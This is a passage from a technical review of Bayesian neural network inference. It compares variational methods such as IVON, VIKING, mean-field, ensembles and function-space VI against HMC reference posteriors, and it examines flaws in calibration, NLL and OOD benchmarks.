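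IVON and VIKING also differed in temperature. IVON's effective sample size equalled the number of training examples, which corresponds to the full ELBO. VIKING multiplied its KL term by a factor $\beta$, which was $10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-7}$ on Imagenette. Even if VIKING averaged the log-likelihood over images, the full KL weight on CIFAR-10 would have been $2\times10^{-5}$, so its posterior was colder by a factor of at least 20. IVON's average confidence on CIFAR-10 was 76% at an accuracy of 84%. The linear theory predicts this underconfidence on familiar inputs for an uncooled mean-field posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared seven methods and found that IVON improved markedly with cooling. The comparison between VIKING and IVON therefore lacks a cooled IVON baseline.

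Fadel and colleagues also report that IVON learned nearly identical variances for all the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, and they take this as a sign of an inaccurate approximation. The approximation may be inaccurate, but the similar variances don't necessarily result from poor training, because the exact mean-field optimum in the regression with 1,024 weights also has identical variances.

### An impossible calibration error

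IVON had a lower calibration error (ECE) than VIKING on Imagenette, at 0.069 ± 0.011 against 0.077 ± 0.001, but the difference is smaller than the spread between IVON's runs. The ECE column also has a more serious problem.

The standard ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average of $1-p$, where $p$ is a prediction's confidence. Within a bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the average distance between $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Correct predictions contribute $1-p$ and wrong ones contribute at most 1. On MNIST, every reported value exceeds this limit.

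| Method on MNIST | Accuracy | Average confidence | Highest possible ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.247 |
| VIKING | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.017 | 0.096 |
| IVON | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| SWAG | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.036 | 0.788 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.048 | 0.784 |

Fadel and colleagues cite the usual reference for ECE, and their appendix gives no other formula. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce the 0.247, because a few uncertain digits would count as much as thousands of confident ones. This is a guess, and it does not obviously explain why SWAG scores between 0.69 and 0.79 on all four datasets it was run on. VIKING's and IVON's values on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are within the possible range, but they presumably come from the same code.

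NLL is the safer basis for comparison, although one of the baseline NLLs also looks wrong. The deep ensemble has an NLL of 0.670 on FashionMNIST, against 0.410 for a single network. Averaging the predictions of several networks cannot give a higher NLL than the networks' average NLL, so either the ensemble's members were much worse than the single networks or the calculation is faulty.

### Unfamiliar inputs

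For OOD detection, Fadel and colleagues scored each input by its model uncertainty, measured as the largest variance of any class probability across posterior samples. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | VIKING | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (letters) | 0.913 | 0.918 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST | 0.830 | 0.739 |
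| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.714 |

The gap of about 0.1 on FashionMNIST is the most informative result here. VIKING and IVON had nearly the same accuracy and NLL on that dataset, so better training of the mean weights is a less likely explanation than it is on CIFAR-10. Miani and colleagues' method, which puts all its probability in the kernel, scored higher than VIKING on the FashionMNIST–EMNIST pair, at 0.928, but its NLL on FashionMNIST was 1.529.

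VIKING seems to have the same advantage in a regression on ten points from a sine wave, where its error bars widened beyond the data while IVON's samples gave little information about uncertainty. VIKING used a different projection there, based on gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, and predicted with a linear approximation of the network. Under that approximation, movement in the kernel cannot change predictions at the training points, so part of the pattern is built into the method. Shen and colleagues show IVON producing wider error bars between clusters in their own toy problem, and Odgers and colleagues found that IVON's error bars at the data grew with the width of the network. None of the toy comparisons between VIKING and IVON includes HMC.

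## Comparison with near-exact posteriors

Without a reference such as HMC, we can't tell whether a better NLL or AUROC comes from a closer match to the true posterior or from something else. In linear regression the true posterior has a formula, so we can check the match directly. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, drew 100 points around a straight line with noise that grows with $x$, then fitted a line assuming a noise variance of 1 everywhere. The exact posterior puts the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. A Gaussian with independent weights of equal variance matched that posterior almost perfectly.

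They then widened the Gaussian in steps. Its log-likelihood on 10,000 test points improved as it moved further from the true posterior. The widest version scored best, but it put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, so an analyst who chose it for its score could no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero. The score improved because the model assumed a noise variance of 1, while the actual variance averages about 1.8, and the extra spread in the weights made up for part of the difference.

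Deshpande and colleagues also give an example in which the model is correct. With limited data, even the exact posterior's predictions differ from the process that generated the data, and a poor approximation can be closer by chance. On average over datasets drawn from the model and its prior, no predictive distribution has a higher log-likelihood than the exact one. NLL can therefore test an approximation on data simulated this way, but on a fixed benchmark the exact posterior need not have the best NLL.

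### Ten methods on small networks

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, made the same point for neural networks. They compared ten inference methods with HMC, using a standard Gaussian prior, the true noise level and one hidden layer of 50 units for regression. In one task the data followed $y=0.1x^3$ plus noise, with no training points between −1 and 1. HMC's error bars widened in that gap. Probabilistic backpropagation gave the same average prediction with much narrower error bars, yet it had a better test log-likelihood (−0.25 against −0.42). In the gap, the true curve happens to lie close to the average prediction, so the test log-likelihood did not penalize the unjustified confidence.

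They designed a second regression task so that the prior suited the data and HMC was well calibrated. The table gives results for HMC and six of the ten methods.

| Method | Error (RMSE) | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.33 | −41.1 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 1.70 | −26.7 | 64% | 1.47 |
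| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 1.11 | −13.9 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.45 | −6.0 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.7 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |

Even here, the scores are imperfect guides to predictive uncertainty. Stochastic-gradient HMC, which replaces the full gradient with a noisy minibatch estimate, had a better log-likelihood than HMC, but its intervals were 46% wider. The factorised posterior's intervals had nearly the right average width but missed more than half of the test points.

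Yao and colleagues concluded that methods designed to capture structure in the posterior did not match HMC better, probably because the true posteriors lacked the kinds of dependence those methods model. The results in the table are somewhat more favorable to structure. The matrix-variate and flow posteriors both beat Bayes by Backprop on error, log-likelihood and coverage, but both had narrower intervals than HMC, and the flow's were only about half as wide. Much of the comparison with HMC rests on plots of the predictions, with no numerical measure of distance, so the experiment doesn't show how much closer either posterior came to HMC.

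### Running HMC on a modern network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint with a probability that corrects for the simulation's errors. The samples follow the true posterior in the limit of infinitely many iterations. Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so most researchers have used HMC only for very small networks.

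No test can prove that a chain has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. *Flexible Variational Bayes based on a Copula of a Mixture* (2021) cites work in which HMC chains failed to converge for neural network weights, and therefore compares only predictions, not posterior densities, for its own network. Depth seems to make HMC less reliable, since the HMC samples of Farquhar and colleagues became less accurate in deep ReLU networks.

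Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 TPU chips. For a prior with standard deviation $\alpha$, they simulated each trajectory for a time of $\pi\alpha/2$, which would give independent samples if the posterior were the same as the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, that is 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three chains of 290 iterations, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes training examples depend on one another, with a layer that does not.

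$\hat R$ measures convergence by comparing the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that a single chain varies about as much as all the chains together. For the predicted probabilities on test images, 91% of the values were below 1.1, and for a text model on film reviews 98% were. Most individual weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space, although their predictions overlapped much more than their weights did.

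Izmailov and colleagues then compared cheaper methods with HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images on which the two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\sum_c\big|\hat p(c\mid x_i)-p(c\mid x_i)\big|.$$

If HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another method gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the two methods predict the same class, and the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.2.

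The table also gives results on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which shows how close a method could reasonably come to HMC.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Corrupted: accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
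| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| The same, cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

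Langevin dynamics adds calibrated noise to ordinary SGD updates, and the version of stochastic-gradient HMC used here also adds momentum. Of all the methods that average over several networks, mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC. On clean images it closed about 47% of the gap in total variation between a single network and a separate HMC chain, while the deep ensemble closed 65% and the best sampler 78%. The ensemble came closer than mean-field inference even though it has no explicit prior or posterior and mean-field inference is designed to approximate the posterior.

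Calibration showed the opposite pattern, with deep ensembles and mean-field inference best calibrated and HMC underconfident. The mean-field network was more confident than HMC on the CIFAR-10 test images, whereas the linear theory predicts that mean-field inference has too much variance on familiar inputs. This does not directly contradict the theory, which concerns predictive variance, because a classifier's confidence also depends on its average outputs. The mean-field network's means also started at a solution that SGD had found, and its posterior describes the neighbourhood of one solution, while HMC moves between many.

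### When the near-exact posterior predicts badly

HMC was the least accurate method on the corrupted images, slightly worse than even a single network. The cyclical sampler was closer to HMC than Langevin dynamics was, and less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior made HMC much more robust to corruption, so the poor result is largely due to the posterior at $T=1$.

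One possible reason comes from the linear model. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the true posterior keeps the full prior variance, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero. This difference doesn't show on clean images, but it does on noisy or blurred ones, where each sampled network adds its own random signal to the hidden units. In a linear regression, averaging the predictions would cancel these signals, but in a network with nonlinear activations it may not.

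A variational posterior may score well on a robustness benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C because it differs from the true posterior, for example by being too narrow in directions that the training data do not constrain.

OOD detection is also a poor test of how closely an approximation matches the true posterior. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, HMC's confidence scores detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.857. A deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which uses no weight posterior, reached 0.991 and 0.882. If HMC is close to the true posterior, an accurate approximation with this network and prior should score about 0.88 on house numbers, and one that scored 0.95 would be inaccurate.

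### A competition scored by closeness to HMC

A competition at NeurIPS 2021, described in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), used the HMC samples as its reference. The organisers ranked entrants by how closely their predictions matched HMC's instead of by accuracy. According to the competition's website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the light track used only CIFAR-10, and the extended track added medical images and regression datasets with a gap in the inputs. Each problem had a compulsory architecture, so entrants could not win by changing the network.

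The competition received hundreds of submissions, and the winning entries all used approximations that cover several modes of the posterior. The first prize went to a team that included Thomas Möllenhoff and Yuesong Shen, who later worked on IVON. The organisers concluded that covering several modes matters a great deal and that deep ensembles should count as Bayesian approximations. The result is weaker evidence about correlations within a mode, because the winning entries also covered several modes and used other new ingredients.

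In a more systematic comparison, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) trained a range of methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 20-layer architecture and measured their total variation from the public HMC samples. It also ensembled separately trained copies of each method. Its signed calibration error is accuracy minus confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence.

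| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Signed calibration error | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 0.296 | −0.045 | 0.172 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 0.387 | −0.046 | 0.161 |
| Bayes by Backprop, ensemble | 92.9% | 0.228 | +0.018 | 0.122 |
| IVON, an earlier version | 84.2% | 0.464 | +0.024 | 0.145 |
| IVON, ensemble | 88.1% | 0.388 | +0.077 | 0.107 |
| Rank-1 factors, four components | 88.1% | 0.363 | +0.041 | 0.116 |
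| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.216 | +0.007 | 0.132 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 0.250 | +0.042 | 0.130 |
| SWAG, ensemble | 94.0% | 0.258 | +0.099 | 0.107 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.174 | +0.003 | 0.144 |
| HMC | 90.3% | 0.320 | +0.068 | 0 |

The deep ensemble had the best NLL in the table and almost perfect calibration, but six other methods were closer to HMC. The ensemble of IVON networks had the second-worst NLL but tied for the closest match to HMC. Across the fourteen weight-based methods tested, the rank correlation between NLL and total variation from HMC is only about 0.1. HMC is clearly underconfident, so a method that matched it exactly would have a worse calibration error than most of the other methods.

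Here the deep ensemble did worse than several single-mode methods, whereas Izmailov and colleagues' ensemble of 50 did well. One possible reason is ensemble size, since Seligmann and colleagues say that deep ensembles typically have five to ten members.

### What else changes between methods

These numbers look like a ranking of posterior families, but the families are only one of the things that differ.

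The first difference is temperature. Seligmann and colleagues multiplied the KL term of Bayes by Backprop by 0.2, which amounts to counting every training example five times, but trained the rank-1 factors with the full KL term. The HMC reference has a temperature of 1. Some of the overconfidence of Bayes by Backprop relative to HMC therefore comes from its settings, and rank-1 factors might lose part of their lead at equal temperature. In their regression experiments, they tried KL factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the smaller ones generally scored better, which also tempts researchers proposing new methods to tune this setting.

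They also used a different prior for IVON, with precision 50 rather than the 5 used for HMC. The training data probably differed too. Their ordinary network reached 92.5% accuracy, against 83.4% for the one that Izmailov and colleagues trained, and their IVON settings include a correction for data augmentation, which the HMC runs did not use. If so, none of these methods was approximating exactly the posterior that HMC sampled. That would also explain why a single ordinary network had a better NLL than HMC.

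A difference in accuracy affects every other score. A variational method that trains badly will have a high NLL and a high total variation even if the spread of its predictions is right. This is especially a problem for mean-field inference, because the later results for IVON suggest that poor optimisation was partly responsible for the poor mean-field results in older papers.

The number of posterior samples matters more than papers tend to acknowledge. If the probability that a sampled network gives to a class has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 10 independent samples has a standard error of 0.095, and the average over 50 has a standard error of 0.042. Total variation sums absolute differences, so these errors don't cancel over the test set, and many of the gaps between methods in the table are only 0.01 to 0.03. Seligmann and colleagues used 50 samples on CIFAR-10 and 10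 on their larger datasets. Izmailov and colleagues used 50 for mean-field inference but 900 for Langevin dynamics.

Coverage of several modes may be the largest confound for claims about structure. A single mean-field posterior had a total variation of 0.161, rank-1 factors, which correlate the weights and also have four components, had 0.116, and an ensemble of mean-field posteriors had 0.122. Most of the gain is therefore available without any correlations inside a component. However, the HMC visualisations of Izmailov and colleagues show regions of high probability with complicated shapes, which a single chain can cross. A Gaussian centred on one point would miss most of such a region whatever its covariance.

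Even with careful controls, agreement and total variation compare only average predictions, whereas model uncertainty concerns the spread around that average. Suppose HMC gives a class an average probability of 0.7. All of its sampled networks might predict 0.7, or 70% of them might predict 1 and the rest 0. If HMC had the second pattern and an approximation had the first, the total variation between them could still be zero. Izmailov and colleagues show that the second pattern occurs, with test images for which the HMC chain moves between probabilities near 1 and near 0 for the true label. So even the best reference studies for large networks have not directly tested predictive variance.

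The HMC reference may also be wrong. Seligmann and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the HMC samples because predictions from different chains agree too little. One chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of clean test images and 14% of corrupted ones. Differences between methods that are much smaller than the difference between chains therefore deserve little weight.

### Recent comparisons are few and small

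The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives the 2021 study as its example of a gold-standard reference. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons with a sampled or exact posterior are much smaller and mostly examine mean-field inference alone.

*Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the smallest network, which has six parameters, two hidden units and a sine activation. Mean-field inference overestimated the parameter uncertainties relative to HMC, and its joint samples showed no correlation. The paper's method fits the mean-field posterior, uses it to find the parameters that most affect the output, and then runs HMC. The resulting uncertainties were close to those of full HMC. The mean-field overestimate is unexpected, because in a Gaussian model mean-field inference never overestimates the variance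 of a weight, but Margossian and Saul also saw overestimates in some non-Gaussian problems. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* has the firmest result on predictive variance, but only for models that are linear in their weights.

*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025), another version of *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a wider range of networks. It fitted 500 noisy points from $\sin(10x)\,x^2$ with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units, and with one to six layers of 20 units. HMC had lower error than mean-field inference at every width. But its intervals were too narrow to cover the true function often enough, and in wide networks their coverage fell almost to zero outside the training range. Mean-field ReLU networks had better coverage. Mean-field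 sigmoid networks with 1,000 or more units returned to the prior, as Coker and colleagues' theorem predicts.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the HMC chains mixed poorly, but the model may also have contributed to the narrow intervals. Their prior for the noise level is a half-normal with a scale parameter of 0.001, while the noise they added to the data had a parameter of 0.25. This prior pulls the estimated noise down, so the model treats each observation as more precise than it is, and the true posterior over the weights becomes too narrow. HMC's intervals could then accurately reflect the posterior of a badly specified model. Coverage of the true function cannot distinguish poor mixing from a badly specified model.

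Neither 2025 study tests a structured variational posterior. Sheinkman and Wade estimate that variational inference with a full covariance matrix would take at least a hundred times as long as HMC for their wider networks, which removes the reason to use it. The most direct comparison of structured and factorised posteriors with HMC is therefore still the one by Zhang and colleagues from 2017. It favoured matrix-variate posteriors, but it measured agreement with HMC by correlation, so it did not check the size of the variances. It would be feasible on small networks to hold the prior, temperature, accuracy and number of modes fixed, vary only the covariance, and compare predictive variances with those of HMC. The evidence would be much better if someone had done this at several widths and depths.

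### Matching functions instead of weights

One reply to all this is that nobody needs the right distribution over weights. A network's weights matter only through the function that they compute, so the proper target is the distribution over functions. Rudner and colleagues build a method on this view in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Each draw of the weights $W$ gives a function $f$, so a variational posterior $q(W)$ implies a distribution $q(f)$, and the prior over weights implies a prior over functions. They replace the KL term of the ELBO with the divergence between the two distributions over functions, which satisfies

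$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

Many weight settings can give the same function, and differences among them affect the divergence over weights (the right side) but not the divergence over functions (the left side). The same inequality holds with the true posterior in place of the prior. A variational posterior that is close to the true one over weights is therefore at least as close over functions, but one that is far from it over weights may still give nearly the same predictions as the true posterior.

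In real networks, a Gaussian that fits only one of the interchangeable arrangements of the hidden units can have a large KL divergence from the exact posterior with no loss in its predictions. The same thing happens in Ober's symmetric one-weight model and, on a larger scale, in the HMC chains that overlapped in their predictions but not in their weights. A large KL divergence over weights is therefore weak evidence against a variational posterior.

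But the main complaints against mean-field inference already concern functions. The missing in-between uncertainty and the inflated variance at the training data in linear regression are both errors in the variance of the output. In a linear model, the outputs at $K$ linearly independent inputs determine all $K$ weights, so the divergence between functions equals the divergence between weights, and the best factorised posterior is unchanged. In the regression with 1,024 weights and data along one direction, its variance along the data would still be about 20 times too large.

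In practice the function-space divergence is out of reach for a network, and Rudner and colleagues approximate it in several stages.

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation around the mean weights $m$, which is $f(x;m)+J(x)(W-m)$, where $J(x)$ holds the gradients of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Take a finite set of inputs, called context points. With a factorised Gaussian over the weights, the approximate outputs there are jointly Gaussian with covariance $JSJ^\top$, where $S$ is the diagonal covariance of the weights.
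3. Compute the KL divergence between this Gaussian and the corresponding one for the prior, which has a formula.
4. Repeat for several random sets of context points and keep the largest value, because the exact divergence is the supremum over all finite sets.

To save computation, they use the full formula only for the last layer and a single random sample for the others. They describe the estimate in the fourth step as crude. It can fall below the supremum but never exceed it, so the KL term tends to be too small and the objective may not be a lower bound on the evidence.

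The choice of context points also changes the answer. If the data direction $u$ is the only context point in the 1,024-weight regression, a factorised posterior can match the true variance of 0.048 along $u$ exactly, provided its weight variances average 0.048. But the true variance in the other 1,023 directions is 1, so the posterior variance there is about 21 times too small on average. If the context points span every direction, the posterior variance is again almost right in those 1,023 directions and 20 times too large along $u$. Moving the objective to functions lets the modeller choose where the error falls, but a factorised posterior still lacks the correlations needed to remove it.

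Rudner and colleagues report better accuracy, robustness and detection of unfamiliar inputs than a wide range of other methods. Their approach also allows priors that explicitly favour high uncertainty away from the training data, which is a sensible goal. But with such a prior, the method may be approximating the posterior of a different model. As with the other methods, it is therefore unclear whether its benchmark scores reflect an accurate approximation of the original model's posterior.

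The function-space view also implies a stricter test of faithfulness than the HMC comparisons have used. Two distributions over functions are the same only if they agree on the joint distribution of the outputs at every set of inputs, including how much the outputs vary and whether they rise and fall together. Total variation, as used in those comparisons, compares only the average prediction at one input at a time.
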